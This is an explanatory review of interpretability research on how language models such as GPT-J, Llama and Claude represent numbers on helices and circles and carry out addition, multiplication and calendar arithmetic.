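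Further checks make it unlikely that the helix works only because its nine adjustable functions could fit any data. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect on the answers. When they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and used it to patch in the other 20%, it still beat PCA. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing everything at that position. These results are good evidence that GPT-J depends on the helix when it adds.

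The helix does worse than PCA on three of the tasks. For multiplication by 1.5 it recovers only 66% of the effect, and for division by 5 it is no better than a polynomial. PCA does slightly better even on solving x−a=0, where the model only has to repeat a. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's representation of numbers has additional structure that the helix doesn't capture. The weak result for multiplication matters for a+bi problems because the rectangular rule requires four products before any sums. Multiplying by 1.5 is also easier than computing those products, since one factor never changes.

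### From two helices to one

To work out 36+59, the model has to bring information about both numbers to the last token, where it produces the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 27, does the addition in four steps.

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
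3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to produce the helix for a+b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Several experiments support this outline. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads has 84% of the effect of patching them all. Of these 20, 11 mainly pass on the helices for a and b, 5 pass on the helix for a+b, and 4 carry a mixture of all three. At some layers, a helix for a+b with nine parameters accounts for the last token's effect on the answer better than a PCA with 27 dimensions. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 fit this helix increasingly well, and these MLPs affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLPs have more direct influence on the answer.

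The pattern also appears inside the MLPs. GPT-J still solves 80% of the sums it was tested on when only 1% of its MLP neurons are active and the rest are fixed at their average values. The inputs to these active neurons vary in waves, most commonly with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The waves are mainly in a and b separately before layer 19 and mainly in a+b afterwards. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

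This account attributes less of the arithmetic to attention than Zhou and colleagues do. The accounts may differ partly because of what was measured. In GPT-J, the heads that pass on the helix for a+b get it from earlier MLPs, so an attention layer can output the right remainder without having calculated it. The two groups also studied different models, and Zhou and colleagues had trained theirs further on addition.

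Whether the model uses complex multiplication depends on step 3, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how this step works. The line is easy to explain, because adding the two helices also adds a and b along it. The circles need a nonlinear step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs use the angle-sum identities, as in the Clock, but they could not isolate this calculation in the model. They have shown only that step 3 takes in the points for a and b and produces the point for a+b.

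A Pizza, which averages the two points instead of multiplying them, would also fit that description. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not apply to GPT-J the tests that distinguish the two methods in toy networks, and they mention the Pizza as a reason for caution. They call the procedure a Clock because the a+b helix is present, but the helix is only evidence that the model calculates the sum, not of how it does so.

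The Clock explains Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, less well than it explains GPT-J or Pythia. The helix works well for Llama's input numbers, but the helix for a+b has less effect at the last token than it does in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because of its different MLP design. They note that other researchers, who explain arithmetic as a collection of heuristics, had found neurons in a Llama model unlike those in GPT-J.

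### Why a line would not be enough

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well GPT-J could add numbers using only a line, without the circles. They fitted a straight line to the model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, added pairs of points along it, and checked whether each result was closest to the right answer. Although the line fit very well, with an R² of 0.997, this method got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

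On a line, a small relative error is often larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers. Levy and Geva give the example of 120, which a 1% error can turn into 121. The circles work as a kind of error correction, because neighbouring numbers on a circle of period 10 are 36° apart however large they are. A model can therefore be off by almost 18° and still find the right last digit.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to decline as numbers get larger, which would explain why it errs on the low side more often. A failure to carry is probably not the cause, because GPT-J was not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to more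 than 10.

### Where the circles come from

Models from different developers represent numbers in very similar ways. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, but the embeddings of other shared tokens agreed much less.

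They also built a probe out of sine waves and trained it on numbers in natural text, such as quantities in recipes and medical records. In most layers of the six models they tested, the probe identified more than 90% of numbers it had not seen in training. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary sentences, so findings from experiments that use only sums may not generalise.

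Štefánik and colleagues then took multiplication and division problems that the models had got wrong and pushed the activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Later layers can evidently use an answer in this form. But the researchers supplied the answer themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would calculate a product.

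*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why the circles arise. It reports Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in other kinds of language model and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A peak in the Fourier transform may therefore reflect only how common each number is.

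A simple construction from their paper shows how a peak can be useless. Put each number n on a line at

$$e(n)=5\,(n\bmod 10)+B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor,$$

where the last term is B times the number without its last digit. If B is 0.03, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so one can read off the last digit. If B is 31, the number 7 is at 35, between 10 at 31 and 11 at 36. Numbers with different last digits are now mixed together along the whole line, and the best linear classifier does little better than guessing. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because the average position of each group relative to the others is the same.

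This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, linear probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and near 0 on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10. A shallower LSTM did no better, so the number of layers did not explain the gap. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output as a transformer does, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

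The training text also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, preserving only the overall frequencies, the peaks survived but the transformer's score fell from 85 to about 0. When they swapped in sequences of numbers from other documents, so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the score was 29. When at most one number was visible at a time, it was 45. The model therefore learns last digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's score to 72 but slightly raised the score of Mamba-2, another architecture.

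Models trained only on addition can learn circles for a different reason, which depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, and the model has to add 412,700 and 135,600. The last groups add up to 1,300, so the model has to output 300 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, which makes a circle useful again. If every number in the task fits into one token, the model doesn't need modular addition.

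Fu and colleagues trained one model on sums of numbers with up to nine digits and another on sums of numbers with up to three, so only the first had to handle several tokens. They trained circular probes to read the last digit from the angle of a number's embedding. The probes were 84% accurate on the first model and 11% accurate on the second, compared with 10% for guessing. The second model also had no peaks at the decimal periods, so this comparison shows the effect of the tokenizer. The LSTM is the better example of a model with peaks but no usable circle.

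The same reasoning may explain an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues. When they trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, with one token per number, it learned no Fourier features, reached only 94.44% accuracy and was often wrong by one. GPT-2-small got 53.95% right from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with embeddings from a model trained on text. Those embeddings already contained the circles, which training on addition alone had not produced.

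The periods come from the way people write numbers. A model that Fu and colleagues trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. In large pretrained models, probes read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, but mostly performed at chance for modulo 7. The exception was DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested, which scored 84 for modulo 7.

Fu and colleagues warn against inferring from a spectrum alone that a model has learned remainders, and they cite the work of Zhou and colleagues as one example. The warning is sound, but it hardly affects the main results on addition, because Zhou and colleagues also removed the waves and observed the resulting errors, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched their fits into a running model. Fu and colleagues also used probes to recover remainders nearly perfectly from GPT-2-XL.

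### One real number per helix

On the helix, a single number a determines the position on the line and on all four circles, so changing a only moves the point along one curve, however many circles the fit includes. This makes the helix different from polar form, although both combine angles with a distance. In polar form, the modulus and the argument can vary independently, so complex numbers fill a plane.

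As in the toy networks, one can treat the points on each circle as complex numbers of length one. But the angle gives the remainder of a real number after division by the circle's period. The angle and the two coordinates don't represent the argument or the real and imaginary parts of any number in the prompt.

If a model read (3+2i)(1−4i) in this way, it would start with separate helices for 3, 2, 1 and 4, each at its own token, which is closer to rectangular form than to polar form. It could add the two complex numbers by using the same procedure once for each coordinate. To multiply them, it would first have to find the four products by some other means, and could then use the helix for the final sums. For the real part, 3+8, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 108° and 288°. They add up to 396°, which is equivalent to 36°, the position of the last digit of 11. The model would not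 compute the argument of the product, −42.3°, at any stage.

Even this goes beyond the experiments, which used whole numbers from zero upwards. Kantamneni and Tegmark included only subtraction problems whose answers were not negative, and Levy and Geva studied only natural numbers. The example has −4 as an input and −10 in the answer, and none of these experiments tested whether negative numbers lie on the same helix.

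## Rules of thumb, lookup tables and the difficulty of multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out how the MLP layers of GPT-J turn the points for two numbers into the point for their sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who studied some of the same models, argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. They describe these heuristics as many narrow rules, each carried out by a single neuron, which together raise the score of the right answer above the others.

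### Neurons with simple patterns

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, but report mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They used four-token prompts, such as 226−68=, that the model answers correctly. To find which components affect the answer, they used activation patching, replacing the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with those from an unrelated prompt, such as 21+17=.

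Very few attention heads had much effect. Three heads that matter for all four operations copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position, where the MLPs of the middle and late layers produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer reliably only at that position and from layer 16 on. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

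They then patched the MLP neurons one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to answer correctly. To see what these neurons do, they plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. Some division neurons raise the scores of a few unrelated answers.

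A few such rules can single out one number. For 226−68, a rule for answers from 150 to 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would leave only 158. No single rule has to be reliable, because each adds only a little to the scores of the answers that fit it.

Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if more than 60% of the prompts the rule covers were among those where the neuron was most active or, for rules about answers, where it contributed most to the right answer. They found that 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation follow at least one rule. This test is lenient because the list contains many rules with many possible settings, and the researchers wrote it after looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that the patterns may reflect how people make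 sense of the neurons rather than how the model works.

The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by 29% on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. The researchers also switched off, for each prompt, neurons whose rules fit its numbers and answer. This caused far more errors than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules therefore predict which neurons the model depends on for a given problem, so they are more than a loose description made after the fact.

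The rules of thumb explain the model's mistakes less well. Problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so missing rules did not cause the mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer only slightly less support in total.

The rules also seem to be the model's main method from early in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia at intervals of 10,000 steps, starting at step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well. Removing matching neurons ruined its answers at every stage. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced. Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, memorised its training pairs before it relied on circles.

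### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mixture of rules in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the model works out 36+59. The researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, with 30 million features. Few of these are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influence one another on a single prompt, and tested parts of such graphs by changing the features in the original model.

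On 36+59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can therefore be off by up to 4 without changing the answer.

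Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. It is also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit.

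Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, with no such procedure. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to calculate them in a different way. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method.

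The evidence from the graph is limited too. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, so the graph is a hypothesis until an intervention on the original model confirms it.

### Are the rules and the circles the same machinery?

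Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Yet many of their rules are easy to build from circles. In Llama's first MLP layer, for instance, one neuron is active for numbers ending in 8. On a circle of period 10, the wave

$$\cos\big(36^\circ(n-8)\big)$$

is 1 for these numbers, 0.81 for numbers ending in 7 or 9, and lower for all others. A neuron that subtracts 0.9 and then applies a ReLU would be active only when the last digit is 8.

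Claude's lookup-table feature could work in the same way. The sum

$$\cos\big(36^\circ(a-6)\big)+\cos\big(36^\circ(b-9)\big)$$

is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. For every other pair of last digits it is at most 1.81, so a neuron with a threshold of 1.9 would respond to that pair alone. A rule about a range, such as answers from 150 to 180, would need the helix's line or slower waves instead.

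These constructions show only what is possible, but they fit the measurements in GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the important neurons vary in waves. Circles and rules could then both describe the same mechanism, in which the model represents numbers on circles and its neurons apply rules to them.

If so, a model can represent numbers on circles without multiplying complex numbers. The neuron for 6 and 9 adds a wave in a to a wave in b and applies a threshold, without combining two rotations. The model would need 100 such neurons to cover every pair of last digits, or 55 if the order of the numbers did not matter. The Clock instead uses the same formula to calculate two coordinates for every pair.

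However, a model whose individual neurons appear to follow rules could still be using a Clock. Someone who classified the neurons of Nanda and colleagues' network one at a time might also describe each as a rule about certain remainders, because the complex multiplication is visible only in the sum of many neurons. Anthropic's method has a related bias because it is designed to find features that are active on few inputs, so it would tend to divide a smooth wave into separate pieces that look like table entries. There is good evidence that the pretrained models contain circles and neurons with simple patterns, but neither result shows that the models combine rotations.

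### Carrying as a matter of degree

To add long numbers, the model also has to carry from column to column. Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *The Shape of Addition* (2026) using Qwen3-4B, a model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Because the model writes the leftmost digit first, it has to account for carries from columns whose digits it has not yet written.

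Wen and colleagues propose that the model does not treat the carry as a whole number at first. If the digits in the next column to the right add up to r₁, those in the column after that to r₂, and so on, they define the carry potential as

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots$$

In 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4+0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. The hundreds digit is then 1+3+1+1 = 6, and the sum is 651.

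In their account, the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and rounds it down. Noise is harmless when Φ is 1.51 but not when it is 1.95, since a small error would push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The probability of an error is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed error exceeds z times its typical size. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. With that value, the formula predicts errors in about 16% of cases when Φ is 1.95 and almost none when it is 1.51.

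The model's off-by-one errors cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and the formula explains 80% of the variation in their rate. Most errors are off by one, including 657 of the 705 errors at the fifth digit of the answer. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, showed the same pattern, though the formula fit them somewhat less well.

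Wen and colleagues also used probes to read each column's sum and carry potential from the model's final layer. Combining the probed column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the true column sum with the probed carry gave it 90.5% of the time. The model's own output was right 86.3% of the time. The model therefore seems to add the digits within a column more reliably than it works out the carry.

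To test whether the model uses this information, they pushed the final activations from the region for a carry of 1 towards the region for a carry of 2, or the reverse. This changed the output digit, and a smaller push was enough when Φ was already near a whole number. The thresholds they report come from four examples, all with the same column sum. Most of their other evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the final layer, which do not show where or how the model calculates the carry.

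On those maps, the digits 0 and 9 are far apart rather than neighbours on a circle. Wen and colleagues think this explains why the model seldom confuses them. The distance is little evidence about earlier layers, though, because the final layer has to separate ten possible output tokens. Their results are also compatible with GPT-J's errors of 10, which had no clear connection with carrying. GPT-J wrote each two-digit sum as a single token, so it never had to carry from one output token to the next.

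### What a network needs in order to multiply

The rectangular rule for complex multiplication needs four products before any sums, and models seem to need more components to compute products. In Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of Llama, six attention heads were enough to reach 96% to 98% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%. The helix also explained addition much better than multiplication by 1.5.

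Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the problem in small transformers that they trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. These networks write the answer from the units digit upwards. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two factors, counted from the right and starting at 0, then digit k of the product depends on

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,$$

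where the last term is the carry from the column before. The digit itself is the remainder of this total after division by 10. For 12×34, the units column is 2·4 = 8. The tens column is 2·3+1·4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1·3+1 = 4, and the product is 408.

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten of the sixteen products of digits, four from its own column and six from the columns to its right. A two-layer network trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of answers fully right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit quickly and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. A 12-layer network did no better.

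The same two-layer design solved all 1,000 unseen problems when it was trained differently, with a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, each training example included the written working between the problem and the answer. Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens of the working every epoch, until the network had to go straight from the problem to the answer.

In the successful network, each first-layer attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about them at an earlier position. When the network outputs an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed to compute it. Probes could also read the running total ĉ much more accurately from the successful network than from the other network.

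Bai and colleagues say that the first-layer heads form the products, but their formula shows something weaker. A head that gives a fraction α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other has the output

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j,$$

where Aᵢ and Bⱼ are fixed vectors for the two digits. This is a weighted sum, so it can identify the pair 3 and 8 but does not yet contain 24. Later nonlinear steps must supply the product, and the paper does not explain how they do so.

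It does report circles in the final layer of the successful network, where the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and two others arrange each group of five around a pentagon according to the remainder modulo 5. A constant and waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, six functions in all, explain 99% of the variance in this layer, 95% in the weights of the last MLP and 84% in the embeddings. Six functions would explain more than half the variance of ten random numbers, so these figures are less impressive than they look, but 99% is still far above that level.

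The prism represents the answer's digits. It does not show that the network multiplies by turning points around a circle, as Nguyen's network may do when it adds discrete logarithms. Bai and colleagues did not intervene on the waves either. They have stronger evidence about why training fails, because they tested their explanation by changing the training. When they trained the two-layer network to predict ĉ at each step, without any written working, it learned to multiply with 99% accuracy. The design could therefore do the task, but ordinary training did not find the solution.

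*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently depend on distant digits. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But a language model receives the problem as a line of text and would have to build the grid itself.

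Model size and training data may matter more than Bai and colleagues' own experiments suggest. They mention that another group fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on multiplication, and that it scored 95%.

### The mistakes that current small models make

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, with factors of one to four digits. The models had to answer immediately, without tools or written working. The table shows how often they were right and, when the tens digit was wrong, how often it still had the correct parity (odd or even). A random guess among the nine wrong digits would have the correct parity 44.4% of the time.

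| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Accuracy falls quickly as the factors get longer. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of the problems with one- and two-digit factors right, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit factors. Its wrong answers differed from the true product by only 1.1% on average.

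Bolton and colleagues did not find the pattern they expected from Wen and colleagues' work on addition, where errors occur when the carry potential is close to a whole number. For products of two-digit numbers, the formula predicted error rates worse than a constant would have. One reason may be that carries are much larger in multiplication. When a model adds three numbers, the carry is never more than 2, but in 99×99 the tens column carries 17. Carrying still makes multiplication harder, since the models were more accurate on products that needed none.

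The parity result suggests that Qwen3.5-2B represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. A representation like Bai and colleagues' prism would have this effect. If noise moved a 7 around its pentagon without changing its parity, the network would write 1, 3, 5 or 9 instead. This connection is speculative, because Bolton and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and Bai and colleagues' prism comes from a tiny network. Llama and Gemma showed no such effect, perhaps because they were wrong so often that their digits were close to guesses.

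Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the two highest columns look more like those in addition. In the ten-thousands column, 64% of its wrong digits were off by one, and in the hundred-thousands column, 85% were. Few of the problems had answers that long, so these percentages are less certain than the figure for the tens.

### What this suggests for (a+bi)(c+di)

None of these researchers asked a model to multiply complex numbers, so the following is an inference from experiments on ordinary ones.

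A model that answers (3+2i)(1−4i) directly writes 11−10i in several tokens, and it runs through its layers again for each one (a forward pass). To write 11, it needs only the products 3·1 and 2·(−4), and it can leave the other two until it writes the imaginary part. If the real and imaginary parts of both numbers have one digit, every product is in the multiplication table, and a model could look it up much as Claude looks up 6+9.

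It would then have to subtract one product from the other in the same pass. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude can use an intermediate result internally, for example working out 9 and then 27 when given (4+5)·3. The real part of a complex product takes two multiplications in parallel and then a subtraction, which is about the same number of sequential steps. A capable model could therefore probably get 11−10i without writing out its working.

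How models handle signs is the least certain part, because neither Nikankin and colleagues' experiments nor those on the helix included problems with negative answers. A model that dropped the minus sign in i² = −1 would calculate 3+(−8) instead of 3−(−8), and answer −5−10i instead of 11−10i.

Complex numbers with larger parts are harder to multiply. For (34+27i)(58−46i), the real part is 1,972+1,242 = 3,214 and the imaginary part is 1,566−1,564 = 2. A 1% error in one of these products would change the real part only slightly, but it would change the imaginary part by about 16, eight times its true value. Models seem to estimate rough size well, but a rough estimate doesn't help when two large products nearly cancel.

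The chance of getting all four products right is also low. Qwen3.5-2B gets roughly two-thirds of two-digit products right, so if its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 20% of the time. Larger models should do better, but they would still need four correct products where an ordinary multiplication needs one.

Writing out the steps would help because the model could use separate forward passes for each product. Once 1,972 and 1,242 are in the text, the model only has to add them, which should be much easier than the sums of three ten-digit numbers that Wen and colleagues used. A model that often gets 34×58 wrong would still have to split that product into smaller ones, such as 34×50 = 1,700 and 34×8 = 272.

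The limit probably depends on training as well as size. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network handles sixteen products of digits without written working, after training that gradually removed it. A language model trained in a similar way on many products of complex numbers might also learn to do without written working. Unlike their network, it would normally write the highest digit first, so it would need the carries from all the lower columns before it could begin.

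## Calendar questions and line breaks: is the geometry used?

A model can have a circle in its activations without using it to calculate. Months are a good test of this because they repeat every 12. To find the month six months after August, a model could rotate a 12-month circle by 180°, as the Clock would for 8+6 modulo 12. It could also use ordinary addition to get 14, then convert month 14 to February. Several language models have the 12-month circle, but Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which researchers have traced the calculation most closely, uses ordinary addition.

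### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles with a method not specific to calendars. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because a circle takes up two dimensions, an autoencoder tends to cover it with many similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions and looked at the activations each group could reproduce. In GPT-2, one group had the days of the week in order around a circle, and others had the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

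They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8 although it has the circles too, so a model can have the circles without being able to do these sums. Llama and Mistral failed at the same kind of sum when it was written as explicit modular arithmetic, as in 5+3 (mod 7).

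To test whether the circles affect the answers, Engels and colleagues edited the activations at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a plane in which the months lie on a circle and replaced the model's point in that plane with the point for a different month. They also set everything outside the plane to its average, so the point on the circle was the vector's only remaining information about the month. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. In Mistral they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The edits worked nearly as well in the plane from the autoencoder, which they had found without using these prompts.

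In a conference summary, Engels and colleagues write that "the circle is causal". This is true in the sense that later layers get the month from it. But they made these edits before the model had added anything, since it copies the month to the last token only around layers 15 to 17. The experiment can't show whether the model rotates the circle, looks up the answer in a table, or converts August to the number 8, because a model using any of these methods would respond correctly to the edit.

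### Seven points or a continuous ring?

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early" on a given day was slightly closer to the day before in Mistral, and "very late" slightly closer to the day after. This suggested that positions between two days represent times between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue instead that models have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

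Gupta and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. They then had the model predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's point halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane, along the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

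Uncertainty about the day didn't put points in the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the point moved towards the centre of the circle but mostly stayed in line with one of the two days. In excerpts from web pages, points for the same day were widely scattered, mainly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the points formed seven clusters.

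They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. This is weaker evidence for separate states, since they don't know what causes these plateaus, and part of the effect comes from the scores of the weekday names. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or other continuous quantities might behave differently.

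A model could still add by rotation if its states were separate. The Clock algorithm for addition modulo 113 uses only 113 points on each circle and none of the points between them. Those in-between points would matter more for complex numbers, because a complex number's argument can be any angle.

### August as the number 8

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours of the day, with steps of up to two full cycles. For comparison, they gave it ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

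The model's mistakes suggest that it does not answer by rotating around a circle. It answered every question about months correctly when it did not have to count past December, but only 55% when it did. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other. Having to count more months might explain part of the gap, but accuracy also depended on the total of the starting month's number (January is 1) and the number of months added. The model got 68% of questions right when this total was between 12 and 24, and 31% when it was higher.

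Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model does the sum. This method learns a small set of directions in the residual stream that appear to hold one variable, by training them to make interchange interventions succeed. In one such intervention, the researchers copied the starting month from a run on "six months after October" into a run on "two months after April". If the directions hold only the starting month, the answer should change from June to December. The researchers trained the directions separately for each task and tested them on new pairs of prompts.

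The table gives the success rates at the last token in layer 18. The first two columns are for directions just before the layer's MLP, and the third is for directions just after it.

| Task | Starting value | Number added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

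After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. The MLP therefore seems to replace the two inputs with the answer, and this happens in the same layer for questions about months and plain numbers. In ordinary addition, the two inputs are harder to separate even before the MLP.

Feucht and colleagues looked for the circles that Engels and colleagues found, using the same kind of probe. At the token for the starting month or day, they found a circle throughout the model. At the last token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present at that token after layer 18. The probe searches only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so it could have missed a smaller circle.

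Patching between tasks is stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on 6+8= and copied the directions that hold the answer into a run on a question about months. If the model has the number 14 at this stage of both tasks, it should answer February. For months, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without editing. The success rate was at least 40% on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. The researchers had not trained the directions to work across tasks, so the training alone can't easily explain these results.

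Copying in the other direction, from calendar questions into ordinary addition problems, revealed the sum itself. For "six months after August", the predicted answer was 14, or 8 + 6. Over 60% of such patches gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model answer with a month. Questions whose correct answer is March could give 3 or 15, depending on whether the numbers in the question added up to 3 or 15. A 12-month circle can't explain this, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it.

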